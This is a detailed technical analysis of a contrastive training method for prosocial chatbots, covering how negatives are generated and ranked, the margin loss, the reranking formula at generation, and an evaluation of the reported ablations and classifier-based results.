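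BLEU would be a poor way to rank replies by social acceptability. If the reference is the corrected reply about the clerk, "That's a bad idea. it's important to be honest with people", the original reply differs only in having "good" in place of "bad". Ignoring punctuation, it matches ten of eleven words, eight of ten two-word sequences, six of nine three-word sequences and five of eight four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is therefore 74 out of 100, even though it gives the opposite verdict. Social-norm labels provide a different basis for ranking.

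### Where negatives come from

In-batch negatives require almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed their vectors. They are also usually easy to tell apart from the positive example. When An and colleagues plotted the vectors of a translation model trained only on likelihood, the other sentences in the batch were already separated from the correct translation. Training with InfoNCE and in-batch negatives widened that gap but left good and bad translations of the same sentence mixed together.

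CoNT therefore adds the model's own outputs. It first trains the model on likelihood alone until its outputs are reasonable, then has it generate several candidates for each input during training. In most of the experiments, 12 of 16 candidates came from the model and the rest from the batch. Generating text token by token is slow, and training takes two to four times as long as with likelihood alone.

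A separate generator can also write the negatives. Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *RANKGEN*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter encoder to recognise which passage continues a given text. Some negatives were other passages from the same document, and others were continuations written by a language model. They then measured how often the encoder preferred the true continuation to a negative. On books, with 50% as chance, the results were:

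| Negatives used in training | Against passages from the same book | Against generated continuations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages from the same book | 99.1% | 69.8% |
| Generated continuations | 80.2% | 94.7% |
| Both | 99.1% | 92.0% |

Training on one kind of negative transferred only partly to the other. The encoder trained on generated text alone did even worse on harder passages from the same book, at 52.5%, barely above chance. For prosocial dialogue, this suggests that training against off-topic replies will do little for on-topic, unsocial ones. It also suggests that, with a generator like the one Das and Srihari trained to write unsocial replies, the model may learn that generator's faults and miss others.

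### Hard negatives and false negatives

A hard negative is one that the model scores as similar to the anchor. The clearest figures for the value of hard negatives come from research on search engines. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) compares results on MS MARCO, a benchmark for finding passages that answer queries. Each query scores one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or zero if none appears in the top ten, and the scores are averaged. In-batch negatives gave 0.261. Adding negatives that share words with the query raised this to 0.299, and repeatedly searching for the hardest negatives for the current model raised it to 0.330.

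Schroff and colleagues found that the hardest negatives can also ruin training by making the model give every face the same vector. Early in training, the hardest negative is often closer to the anchor than the positive is, so the loss is larger than the margin. Making all the vectors identical lowers the loss to exactly the margin. They therefore chose "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. They also warned that mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate a search for the hardest examples.

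A false negative is a good candidate labelled as negative. Most passages in search data have no label, and developers often treat them as irrelevant. According to Wischounig and colleagues, one team estimated that 70% of the unlabelled passages that a search model ranked highest were relevant. Training on these false negatives penalises the model for scoring relevant passages highly. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to find such passages and relabel them as positives. This modestly improved retrieval scores, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on one collection of benchmarks and by 1.7 to 1.8 on another.

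In-batch negatives for dialogue can also be false negatives. Another speaker in the batch may be planning to keep a lost wallet, and the reply to them, "That's a bad idea, it's important to be honest", would also suit the speaker with the twenty dollars. Such errors are serious under InfoNCE because it pushes hardest on the negatives most similar to the anchor. If that reply joined the negatives in the worked example with a cosine of 0.65, it would be the hardest of them and receive about four fifths of the push. Wang and Liu describe a related problem at low temperatures, where pushing an anchor's nearest neighbours away breaks up groups of items that belong together.

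Developers of search models often protect against false negatives by discarding any negative that is nearly as similar to the query as the positive is. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), for example, describes models for finding document pages that were trained only on negatives with less than 95% of the positive's similarity to the query. This filter would probably do harm in norm training. In the simplified vectors used earlier, the clerk conversation had a similarity of 0.98 with both the "good idea" and the "bad idea" reply, so the filter would have discarded the "bad idea" reply, which the model needs as a negative. A person or a classifier has to read a reply to tell whether it is a false negative or a hard one.

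### A test of the losses on translation

An and colleagues compared the losses by training T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model, to translate Romanian into English:

| Training | Negatives | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood only | None | 28.21 |
| InfoNCE | In-batch | 27.79 |
| InfoNCE | Self-generated added | 29.64 |
| Ranked pairs | In-batch | 29.86 |
| Ranked pairs | Self-generated added | 30.91 |

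InfoNCE with in-batch negatives scored 0.42 BLEU lower than no contrastive loss, though this difference may be noise. Adding self-generated negatives raised BLEU by 1.85, and switching to ranked pairs while keeping in-batch negatives raised it by 2.07. Both changes together raised it by 3.12, less than the sum of the separate gains, so they probably correct some of the same errors.

The best result comes partly from CoNT generating several translations and picking the one with the highest combination of likelihood and cosine similarity to the source. With ordinary generation, the score was 30.54, so training accounts for most of the gain over likelihood alone. In a German-English test with a small model trained from scratch, however, the total gain was 1.37 points, and only 0.51 remained with ordinary generation. InfoNCE with self-generated negatives gained only 0.28 points in that test,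 scoring 34.46 compared with 34.18 for likelihood training. The Romanian result with T5-small is therefore one of the more favourable ones for contrastive training.

A model trained on BLEU rankings might also learn to match reference wording without translating any better. An and colleagues checked this with BLEURT and BERTScore, which use neural networks to compare a translation with the reference. On the Romanian task, BLEURT rose only from 0.272 to 0.281 and BERTScore from 69.09 to 69.33. Two people also ranked outputs for 60 German sentences from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The average rank was 2.48 for CoNT, 3.29 for likelihood training and 1.2 for the human reference. Some of the improvement therefore seems real, though the BLEU gain on the Romanian task may overstate it.

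The advantage of ranked pairs does not extend to every task. When Chen and colleagues trained image models, a plain margin loss gave 50.9% accuracy, a margin loss with semi-hard negatives 57.5%, and the softmax loss 63.9%. Their negatives were other images, with no ranking from better to worse. Translations of a sentence differ in quality, and An and colleagues had a reference for each sentence to rank them by. Replies to the speaker with the twenty dollars also differ in quality, but a classifier would have to rank them, and it puts some in the wrong order.

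## The socially aware n-pair method, step by step

Das and Srihari built their method on CoNT and made two main changes. First, CoNT takes its bad examples from the model being trained and from other items in the batch, and they add examples from a second model built to produce unsocial replies. Second, CoNT ranks the candidates by BLEU, and they multiply BLEU by their classifier's prosocial score. A margin loss then moves the vectors of high-ranking replies closer to the conversation's vector than those of low-ranking replies, while the usual SFT loss teaches the model to write the reference reply. When the trained chatbot responds, it generates several replies and selects one using a formula that again includes the prosocial score.

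### Writing unsocial replies

The second model is a T5 that Das and Srihari fine-tuned on the Moral Integrity Corpus. It learns the distribution $p(A \mid H, R)$, where $H$ is a conversation, $R$ a rule of thumb and $A$ an unsocial reply. In the corpus, $H$ is a question from AskReddit and $A$ is a chatbot's answer, but after fine-tuning $H$ can be any remark. For the remark about the clerk and the rule "It's good to be honest", a suitable output would be "Nice, free money!" The T5 stays fixed while the chatbot trains.

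How unsocial the generator's replies are depends on the answers it was trained on, and it is hard to establish which answers those were. Both the preprint and the published workshop version give a severity threshold of "greater than five", which is impossible on a five-point scale. For a comparison method, Das and Srihari split the same corpus by "prosociality level", training a model of good replies on levels of 4 and above and a model of bad replies on levels of 1 and below. Ziems and colleagues recorded no attribute of that name. If it means the severity rating, Das and Srihari treated highly rated replies as bad when training the generator but as good in the comparison method. If they selected the generator's training examples by severity alone, some of those examples would be answers that uphold a serious rule, and the generator would sometimes write decent replies.

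For every rule in the corpus, a worker also wrote a revised answer that was neutral or in line with the rule. The method does not contrast these revisions with chatbot answers that break the rule, though each such pair would provide a positive and a negative for the same question, ordered by human judgement.

### Selecting among them

The generator writes more replies than training needs, and Das and Srihari keep the ones that most resemble a set of reference remarks. They draw 100 random utterances from ProsocialDialog's "needs intervention" class and turn them into vectors with the generator's encoder. They then group the vectors with K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages. After tuning on validation data, they settled on eight clusters for ProsocialDialog and five for casual dialogue. If $e_i$ is the average vector of cluster $i$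 and $c$ is the vector of a candidate reply, the candidate's score is its average similarity to the $K$ clusters:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \cos(e_i, c) = \frac{c}{\lVert c \rVert} \cdot \left( \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e_i}{\lVert e_i \rVert} \right)$$

The expression on the right follows from the definition of the cosine. Its bracket is the same for every candidate, so the score measures similarity to a single average direction. Clustering only stops a large group of similar utterances from dominating that average. For example, a reply with a cosine of 0.9 to one of eight clusters and 0.3 to the other seven averages 0.375, so it would rank below a vaguer reply with a cosine of 0.4 to every cluster. Scoring each reply by its highest cosine would instead favour replies that closely resemble one type of bad remark.

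The score also doesn't depend on the conversation or the rule. Kim and colleagues defined the class to cover medical emergencies and imminent danger, so the reference utterances are about those topics, and text vectors tend to reflect topic more than attitude. Sound advice such as "You should call an ambulance" could therefore score above "Nice, free money!". For the conversation about the clerk, the selection may well favour replies that mention injury or violence over replies that approve of keeping the money.

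### The candidate pool

The selected replies are combined with replies that the chatbot generates in its current state, and sometimes with replies to other conversations in the batch. Das and Srihari list 12 negatives in their settings, which would form 66 pairs.

Das and Srihari leave out the in-batch negatives in the first stage of training to save time. In CoNT, these negatives add almost no computation because their vectors come from the decoder, which processes the reference texts anyway. Das and Srihari instead get reply vectors from the encoder, which in ordinary training processes only the conversations. Each in-batch reply therefore needs an extra pass through the encoder, and the classifier has to score it again for every conversation that uses it as a negative.

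It is unclear whether the pool includes the reference reply. An and colleagues include it, and it always ranks first because it matches itself perfectly. Das and Srihari define the pool as the union of the three sources above and call its members negative candidates. If the reference is absent, the contrastive loss never compares the human-written prosocial reply to an unsocial one. The highest-scoring generated or borrowed reply then ranks first, even if all of them are poor.

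### Ranking by BLEU times prosocial score

The first part of a candidate's score is its BLEU against the reference reply, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The second part comes from a cross-encoder, a classifier that takes two texts joined into one input instead of comparing vectors made separately. Its input is the reference followed by the candidate, and its output is a raw score $l_s$ for "social" and another, $l_u$, for "unsocial". A softmax turns these into the prosocial score:

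$$P(\text{social}) = \frac{\exp(l_s)}{\exp(l_s) + \exp(l_u)}$$

Only the difference between the raw scores matters. If $l_s$ is 2.9 higher than $l_u$, the prosocial score is 0.95, and if it is 1.4 lower, the score is 0.20. The final ranking uses the product of BLEU and the prosocial score. With invented figures, a pool of four might look like this:

| Candidate | BLEU | Prosocial score | Product | Rank |
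| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rude reply in much the same words as the reference | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0600 | 1 |
| Kind reply in other words | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 2 |
| Kind reply to another conversation | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0098 | 3 |
| Rude reply in other words | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 4 |

The reply to another conversation is the kindest of the four but of no use here, and its low BLEU keeps it out of the top two places. The product also ranks the kinder of two replies higher when their BLEU is the same. But a rude reply comes first, because its BLEU is six times that of the kind reply, while the kind reply's prosocial score is only 4.75 times that of the rude one. Das and Srihari acknowledge such cases in the caption to their overview of the method, where they write that after reranking "some false positives are ranked higher in prosociality".

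The margin loss then works in the wrong direction for this pair. Suppose the kind reply has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the conversation, the rude reply has 0.5, and the margin is 0.01. The loss is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.11, and reducing it moves the rude reply closer to the conversation and the kind reply further away.

Replies that differ from the reference by one word are even harder to demote. The clerk reply with "good" in place of "bad" had a BLEU of 0.74 against the corrected version. To rank below the kind reply in the table, it would need a prosocial score under 0.064, which means the classifier would have to give it about a 94% probability of being unsocial.

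BLEU also works poorly on short texts, because a reply that shares no four-word sequence with the reference scores exactly zero. "Could you give it back? The clerk might have to pay" scores zero for this reason, so its product with any prosocial score is also zero. Smoothed versions of BLEU avoid this by adding small amounts to the counts. Das and Srihari say they use a sequence-level BLEU score but don't say whether it is smoothed. Without smoothing, many kind and rude candidates would tie at zero, and their order would be arbitrary.

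### The margin loss and its sign

For two candidates $C_i$ and $C_j$ with $i > j$, Das and Srihari print the following loss, to apply "if $C_i$ has higher rank". Here $z$ stands for a vector and $m$ for the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{i,j} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(z_H, z_{C_i}) - \cos(z_H, z_{C_j}) + m\big)$$

If "higher rank" means better, the sign is wrong. Suppose a better reply has a cosine of 0.7 and a worse one has 0.4, again with a margin of 0.01. The loss should be zero because the order is already right, but the formula gives 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.01 = 0.31. Training would push the better reply away from the conversation until it was farther away than the worse one.

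In CoNT, the loss subtracts the better candidate's cosine from the worse one's. The printed formula matches this only if the candidates are numbered from best to worst, so that a "higher" rank means a larger number and a worse candidate. The condition $i > j$ fits that reading. The finished chatbot also favours replies with a high cosine, which would make no sense after training with the opposite sign. The error is therefore probably in the wording, not the training. The citation for the loss doesn't settle the question, because it leads to the paper on Adam, a general method for adjusting a model's parameters.

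Das and Srihari also use the same margin for every pair, whereas An and colleagues multiply theirs by the difference in rank. Both losses still reach zero under the same conditions, because if each candidate leads the next by at least 0.01, the first leads the twelfth by at least 0.11. They differ only before they reach zero, when the constant margin puts less pressure on pairs that are far apart in rank. The settings do not include the margin's value.

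### Which parameters the contrastive loss reaches

The total loss is the SFT loss on the reference reply plus the sum of the margin losses over all pairs. No weight balances the two, so their balance depends on the number of candidates. Going from 12 candidates to 16 raises the number of pairs from 66 to 120, which could nearly double the influence of the margin losses. *BRIDO* (2025), a summarisation method with a similar ranking loss, uses an adjustable weight to set this balance.

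The sum's effect on what the model writes depends on where the vectors come from. At each step of a reply, the decoder produces a vector $h_t$, and the model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of $h_t$ with that word's output vector. In CoNT, a candidate's vector is the average of these decoder vectors, so moving a bad translation's vector away from its source's also changes the vectors used to score the next word.

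Das and Srihari, by contrast, take the vectors of the conversation and every candidate from the encoder. T5-base has 222.9 million parameters, according to *Who Needs Decoders?* (2023). About 25 million are embeddings, the input vectors for the tokens, which the encoder and decoder share. The rest of the encoder has about 85 million and the rest of the decoder about 113 million. A loss on encoder vectors can adjust the embeddings and the encoder, which hold just under half of the parameters. It does not directly train the 113 million parameters that turn the encoded conversation into a reply.

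When "That's a good idea" is a negative for the clerk conversation, the encoder processes this reply during training, and the contrastive loss trains the encoder to place it further from the conversation. But when the chatbot answers someone, the encoder processes only the conversation, and the decoder writes the reply. Training could therefore lower the loss by changing how the encoder represents replies, while leaving its representation of the conversation almost unchanged. The decoder would then be about as likely as before to write "good".

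The contrastive loss can still affect the words in two ways. The main one is through the encoded conversation. In a standard encoder-decoder, as *Parameter Sharing Methods for Multilingual Self-Attentional Translation Models* (2018) describes it, each decoder layer draws on the output of the encoder's last layer. If training makes that output reflect more clearly that the speaker plans something dishonest, the decoder has better information, but it still has to learn from the SFT loss what to write in such cases. The other way is through the embeddings. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) explains that in the original Transformer, on which T5 is based, the same matrix supplies both the input embeddings and the output vectors that score the next word. T5-base appears to share this matrix too, since its total parameter count includes it only once. A change to the embedding of "good" therefore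 also changes its score as the next word, but it does so in every conversation, including those where "That's a good idea" is the right answer.

*BRIDO* acts on the decoder directly, because its loss trains the model to give better candidates a higher probability. Training on internal vectors can also change the output if the model uses those vectors to generate text. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues fine-tune large language models with a triplet-based loss that separates benign from harmful internal representations. A decoder-only model uses such representations directly to predict the next word.

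### Two stages of training

Das and Srihari train the chatbot first on ProsocialDialog and then on casual conversation. They added the second stage because models trained only on problematic remarks can overgeneralise and respond inappropriately to ordinary ones. A model can also make the opposite mistake and miss a subtle problem in small talk.

In the first stage, they train four versions of the base model:

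| The model receives | The model writes |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation | Reply |
| Conversation | Rule of thumb and reply |
| Conversation and rule of thumb | Reply |
| Conversation and rule of thumb | Explanation and reply |

The explanations are the reasons ProsocialDialog's workers gave for their safety labels. Special markers separate the parts. The decoder starts from a marker with the safety class the classifier predicted, such as "needs caution". This marker can influence the reply much more directly than the contrastive loss, since the model can learn to associate it with objections and questions.

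In all their experiments, the model receives only the previous turn of the conversation. They chose this to make the task harder. The limit doesn't affect the remark about the clerk, which makes sense on its own, but dialogues in ProsocialDialog have 5.7 utterances on average. If the speaker later adds "Nobody would ever notice", a model that receives only this sentence can't tell from it what nobody would notice, and the rule of thumb may be its only clue to the topic.

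The second stage starts from the base model and produces a final model for each of four datasets: DailyDialog, PersonaChat, EmpatheticDialogues and BlendedSkillTalk. The losses stay the same, but the pool now includes in-batch negatives. These datasets have no rules of thumb, so Das and Srihari trained another model to generate a safety class and a rule from a conversation. Its input also includes control markers for properties such as an objective tone and word overlap with the conversation, which should keep the rule close to what the speaker said.

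In this stage, the chatbot receives the generated rule as guidance, and the unsocial generator receives it as a rule to write against. A rule that misses the point can therefore spoil both the guidance and the negatives. If someone says their neighbour has been shouting all night and the generated rule is "You shouldn't shout at people", the chatbot may lecture the person complaining. The unsocial generator may produce a reply in favour of shouting, which is easy to tell from a good one and has little to do with how a chatbot might fail here.

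The reference replies in the casual datasets are a weaker standard in this stage too, because they come from ordinary talk and may be thoughtless or unkind. In ProsocialDialog, workers wrote the replies as constructive feedback, and other workers checked them for harshness. The SFT loss still raises the probability of an unkind reference reply, and BLEU rewards candidates for resembling it. Only the prosocial score counts against it, and the classifier receives that same reference as half of its input.

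### Choosing a reply at generation

To answer someone, the finished model uses beam search, which extends several partial replies at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. The result is a short list of complete replies. Choosing among them by a separate score is called reranking, and Das and Srihari pick the reply $\hat{y}$ that maximises

$$\alpha \, P(\text{social} \mid \hat{y}) \, \cos(z_H, z_{\hat{y}}) + (1 - \alpha) \prod_{t} p(\hat{y}_t \mid H, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

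The first term is the prosocial score times the similarity that the contrastive loss has trained, and it is where that loss most directly affects the chatbot's final reply. The second term is the probability of the whole reply, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Das and Srihari report that an $\alpha$ of 0.4 worked best on ProsocialDialog's validation set, although their table of settings gives 0.5.

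The two terms differ greatly in size. The first is usually a few tenths, while a reply of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of 0.00000095. The invented example below uses $\alpha$ = 0.4, and its last column replaces the product of token probabilities with the average log-probability per token.

| Reply | Prosocial score | Cosine | Total as printed | Total with average log-probability |
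| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.2280 | −0.188 |
| 20 tokens, each with probability 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.2256 | −0.081 |
| "Oh no", two tokens, each with probability 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.2780 | −0.288 |

The second reply is 38 times as probable as the first, but the printed formula ranks it lower because its prosocial score is 0.01 lower. It would still rank lower if $\alpha$ were 0.01. The prosocial score and the cosine therefore almost entirely determine the ranking among replies of ordinary length. The probability matters only for very short replies, where it has too much influence. "Oh no" ranks first although it is the least prosocial and least relevant of the three. With the average log-probability, the second reply ranks first and "Oh no" ranks last.

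The actual program may well have used something like the last column. An and colleagues print the same product, but their algorithm uses whatever likelihood the beam search returns, and they report length penalties for that search. Beam search programs commonly return a log-probability divided by a power of the length, which *BRIDO* also uses in its contrastive loss. An and colleagues also found that the best value of $\alpha$ varied by task, between 0.2 and 0.5, which would be odd if the second term were almost always close to zero. Das and Srihari's preference for 0.4 would be odd for the same reason, but they do not say which likelihood they used.

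If the method did use the raw product, fluency would suffer less than the table suggests, because beam search has already discarded improbable replies. The more serious limit is that reranking can only choose among the replies beam search finds, which are often much alike, so if every candidate supports keeping the money, the selected reply will too.

The prosocial score also uses less information than in training. When the chatbot is in use, there is no reference reply, so the classifier receives only the candidate, without the conversation. For example, "That's a good idea. it's important to be honest with people" looks like a friendly remark about honesty, but it answers a plan to keep someone else's money. The classifier cannot detect that error from the reply alone, so the cosine has to. But the cosine was trained on rankings that favor close matches to the reference's wording.

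Multiplying the cosine by the prosocial score can cause further problems. If the cosine is negative, a higher prosocial score lowers the product: with a cosine of −0.2, a prosocial score of 0.9 gives −0.18 and one of 0.1 gives −0.02. Negative cosines may be rare among fluent replies to the conversation. With positive cosines, relevance can make up for unsociable content. A reply with a prosocial score of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9 gets 0.45, which beats the 0.43 of a reply with a prosocial score of 0.95 and a cosine of 0.45.

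*ProSocialAlign* (2025) prevents this kind of trade by first removing continuations that would enable harm and then optimising prosocial qualities among those that remain, without changing the underlying model. For part of the first step, the developers fine-tune a model on harmful material, take the direction in which that training moved the parameters, and steer the other way. Once the first step removes a reply, no later score for relevance or fluency can restore it. This applies to harmful replies and also to good ones removed by mistake, which a high cosine could still save in Das and Srihari's formula.

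## What the n-pair experiments found

Before testing their own method, Das and Srihari checked how often chatbots with ordinary fine-tuning respond badly. They took BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters), Flan-T5-XL (3 billion), GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) and LLaMA 2 (7 billion), and fine-tuned each on ProsocialDialog and then on EmpatheticDialogues, a set of conversations about emotional situations. They sampled 500 replies from each model in each of three settings (casual prompts before fine-tuning, casual prompts after it, and problematic prompts after it) and labelled them with their five-class classifier. After fine-tuning, the models did better on problematic prompts, though a large share of those replies still fell into "needs intervention". The fine-tuned models also gave many unsocial replies to casual prompts, which surprised Das and Srihari.

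They concluded from this audit that encoder-decoder models learn prosocial behaviour better than decoder-only ones. The classifier is a weak basis for that comparison because it was less reliable on the decoder-only models. Its agreement with human checkers (kappa) was 0.67 for BlenderBot and 0.58 for Flan-T5-XL, both encoder-decoders, but 0.53 for LLaMA 2 and 0.48 for GPT2-XL, both decoder-only. Some of the difference between the two types may therefore be classifier error.

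### Baselines that act during generation

The main experiments use T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. The SFT baseline is T5-base fine-tuned first on ProsocialDialog and then on a casual dataset. Two other baselines change only how this fine-tuned model chooses each word.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine the model with an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. The new probability of a word $w$ is

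$$\tilde{p}(w) \propto p(w) \left( \frac{p^{+}(w)}{p^{-}(w)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

where $p$ comes from the original model, $p^{+}$ from the expert and $p^{-}$ from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose that after "That's a", the original model gives "good" a probability of 0.4 and "bad" 0.2. The expert gives them 0.2 and 0.3, and the anti-expert 0.6 and 0.1. With $\alpha$ = 1, "good" gets 0.4 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.13 and "bad" gets 0.2 × 0.3/0.1 = 0.6, so "bad" becomes 4.5 times as likely as "good".

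Liu and colleagues designed DExperts to reduce toxicity. According to an automatic toxicity classifier, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of their harmless prompts, and DExperts did so for about 13%. The researchers considered such classifiers far from accurate, so they also asked people to judge the text. People rated the DExperts text less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than the reverse.

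*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) drops the third model and chooses words that are much more probable under a large "expert" model than under a small "amateur" one, in order to avoid repetitive and incoherent text. The ratio of the two probabilities alone can favour nonsense. In one example, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur, which gave it a higher ratio than any sensible word. The method therefore allows only words that are at least a tenth as probable as the expert's top choice.

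For contrastive decoding, Das and Srihari use the SFT baseline as the expert and the DExperts anti-expert as the amateur. Their formulas for both baselines leave out the step that removes improbable words. They probably did include some such limit in practice, because contrastive decoding can produce nonsense without one, yet its replies match the references slightly better than the SFT replies do. The anti-expert's training data raises a bigger doubt. If the "prosociality level" they used to select it was really the severity rating, the anti-expert did not learn from bad replies, and both baselines are weaker than they should be.

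In later work along these lines, *ProSocialAlign* (December 2025) removes its harm direction from the model, then multiplies each word's probability by a power of the probability from a reward model, a second language model trained on preferences about empathy, sensitivity, non-judgement, truthfulness and helpfulness. The user sets the weight of each quality. With Llama 3 8B, the method scored 0.829 for matching the requested weights, compared with 0.693 for a model given the weights in its prompt. The score comes from the same reward models that labelled the training data, so it partly measures how well the system learned to fit those models. With Mistral 7B, a variant of the method did better than the full version on three of five benchmarks.

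### Results on casual conversations

Das and Srihari's main results are for EmpatheticDialogues. The figures are averages of five runs and give the percentage of replies that the classifier put in each problem class:

| Method | Needs intervention | Needs caution | Probably needs caution | Possibly needs caution | Any of the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 6.5 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 34.9 |
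| DExperts | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 14.2 | 32.4 |
| Contrastive decoding | 1.8 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 30.6 |
| Full method | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 13.7 |

The two generation-time methods reduced the two most serious classes by about half, but the milder classes grew, so the totals barely changed. Das and Srihari suggest that changing word scores may not work in very subtle situations. For the driver who threw up, for example, DExperts only changed "so mad at them" in the SFT reply to "so angry with the driver".

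On the other three casual datasets, the full method is compared only with DExperts. The total fell from 9.7% to 6.2% on DailyDialog, from 10.2% to 5.4% on PersonaChat and from 12.7% to 5.2% on BlendedSkillTalk. The classifier also flags about 4 to 10% of the human-written utterances in the casual datasets, so the full method is already within the human range on these three, and the classifier could hardly detect further progress. EmpatheticDialogues, which has many sad and frightening stories, left the most room for improvement.

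The replies also became more like the references. BLEU on EmpatheticDialogues rose from 3.62 for SFT to 4.97. Das and Srihari present this as a gain in fluency and attribute it to most reference replies being prosocial. However, BLEU measures overlap with a reference rather than fluency, and the method ranks its training candidates partly by BLEU.

The other fluency measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the reference reply more predictable. It fell from 12.31 with SFT to 7.37 with the full method. DExperts and contrastive decoding also have a perplexity of 12.31, although both change the word probabilities, so that figure presumably describes the unmodified model. The size of the fall is also suspicious, because the contrastive loss does not directly train the decoder. Even without rules of thumb, perplexity was only 8.23. Something else probably differed between the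 baseline and the full method, such as the safety markers or the training settings, and it may have affected the problem classes too.

### What the ablations isolate

To find out which parts matter, Das and Srihari removed them from the method in turn and repeated the EmpatheticDialogues test:

| Version | Needs intervention (%) | Any problem class (%) | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.9 | 13.7 | 4.97 |
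| No prosocial reranking at generation | 1.8 | 14.0 | 4.27 |
| No prosocial score in the training ranking | 1.6 | 15.2 | 4.11 |
| No rules of thumb | 1.8 | 15.4 | 4.23 |
| No first stage, and InfoNCE as the contrastive loss | 1.7 | 17.3 | 3.99 |
| No unsocial samples | 4.9 | 22.5 | 3.83 |

Removing the unsocial samples made by far the largest difference, a drop from 22.5% to 13.7%. These samples reach the model only through the contrastive loss, so the drop is the best evidence that this loss helps. It also fits the finding by Krishna and colleagues that off-topic negatives do little to teach a model about on-topic ones. But removing the samples may also shrink the candidate pool, and with it the weight of the contrastive loss, so their content may not explain the whole drop.

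The loss could have improved the replies the model writes or only the similarity score it uses to choose among finished replies. The 14.0% result without reranking at generation could help distinguish these explanations, but Das and Srihari do not specify what that run dropped. If it dropped the whole selection formula, the model itself writes fewer problematic replies. If it dropped only the prosocial score and kept the similarity score, the model may still write much the same replies and choose better ones.

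The paper cites the InfoNCE run as proof that its loss works in both stages of training. But this run changes two things at once, because it also removes the model's training on ProsocialDialog. Its 17.3% is still about half the SFT baseline's 34.9%, even though the SFT model did train on ProsocialDialog. Either InfoNCE is nearly as good as the ranked-pair loss here, or the rules of thumb and reranking account for much of the difference.

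The gain over the SFT baseline cannot be credited to the contrastive loss alone, because the baseline also lacks the rules of thumb and the reranking, and no run keeps those two while dropping every contrastive loss. Removing reranking, the training score, the rules and the unsocial samples one at a time lowers performance by 0.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 8.8 points, or 12.3 in total, while the gap to SFT is 21.2. The other 8.9 points could come from the rest of the contrastive loss, from the unexplained difference in the baseline, or from parts that do the same job. For example, if a rule of thumb and the reranker would each prevent the same bad reply, that reply would appear only when both were removed.

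Das and Srihari also report no spread across the five runs, so differences as small as that between 13.7% and 14.0% may be noise.

### Results on problematic remarks

The comparison on the ProsocialDialog test set is fairer in one respect, because the SFT baseline also receives the human-written rule of thumb. The share of replies classed as "needs intervention" was:

| Model | Needs intervention (%) |
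| --- | --- |
| SFT, with the rule | 33.1 |
| Contrastive decoding, with the rule | 31.8 |
| DExperts, with the rule | 28.7 |
| Full method, no rule | 22.8 |
| Full method, writes its own rule first | 22.4 |
| Full method, with the rule | 21.2 |
| Full method, with the rule, writes an explanation first | 24.5 |

Giving the contrastively trained model the rule lowered the share by only 1.6 points, and even without a rule this model did better than the SFT model with one. The rules therefore cannot account for the fall from 33.1% to 21.2%, though the reranking and the safety markers might. Asking the model to explain itself made the result slightly worse.

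Das and Srihari report only the "needs intervention" class for this test, so some replies may have moved only to "needs caution". It is also unclear how many of the replies still classed as "needs intervention" are bad, since the class was meant for users' remarks, not replies.

### Classifiers built from the same labels

ProsocialDialog's labels affect these results at almost every step, including the choice of unsocial samples, the training ranking, the safety markers, the reranking and the final count of problematic replies. Separate classifiers rank the replies and count the problematic ones, but both learned from the same labels, so they are likely to share many mistakes.

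Reranking can select for such mistakes. In a hypothetical case, the model generates eight replies to a remark, all unsocial, and the classifier wrongly passes one unsocial reply in five. If its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of the eight is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and the reranker will then choose a reply that passed. If the classifier used to count unsocial replies makes the same errors, the measured rate falls from 80% to 17% even though every reply is still unsocial. Real candidates resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller.

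The ablations suggest that this kind of selection accounts for little of the total, since removing the prosocial score lowers the result by only 0.3 points at generation and 1.5 in training. A similar effect from the unsocial samples is harder to rule out, because Das and Srihari choose samples that resemble "needs intervention" remarks, train the model to keep its replies away from them, and then count how many replies look like "needs intervention". Without these samples, that class grows more than fivefold. But a model could also keep the count low by avoiding the topics and words typical of the class.

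A classifier can also flag good replies as offensive. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of their chatbot Prost on toxic remarks from Reddit. The version that writes a rule of thumb before replying disagreed with 38.7% of the remarks, compared with 14.8% for the version that only replies. An offensiveness classifier flagged 19.3% of the first version's replies and 6.0% of the second's. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher rate to classifiers wrongly labelling disapproval of an insult as an insult. A fall in flagged replies could therefore mean that a model has become more evasive.

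### Human comparisons

Human judges provide a check that does not depend on the classifier. Das and Srihari drew 200 test items and asked crowd workers to compare two replies at a time, with at least two workers per item and an average kappa of 0.573. All figures are percentages:

| First model | Second model | More prosocial: first / tie / second | Better overall: first / tie / second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
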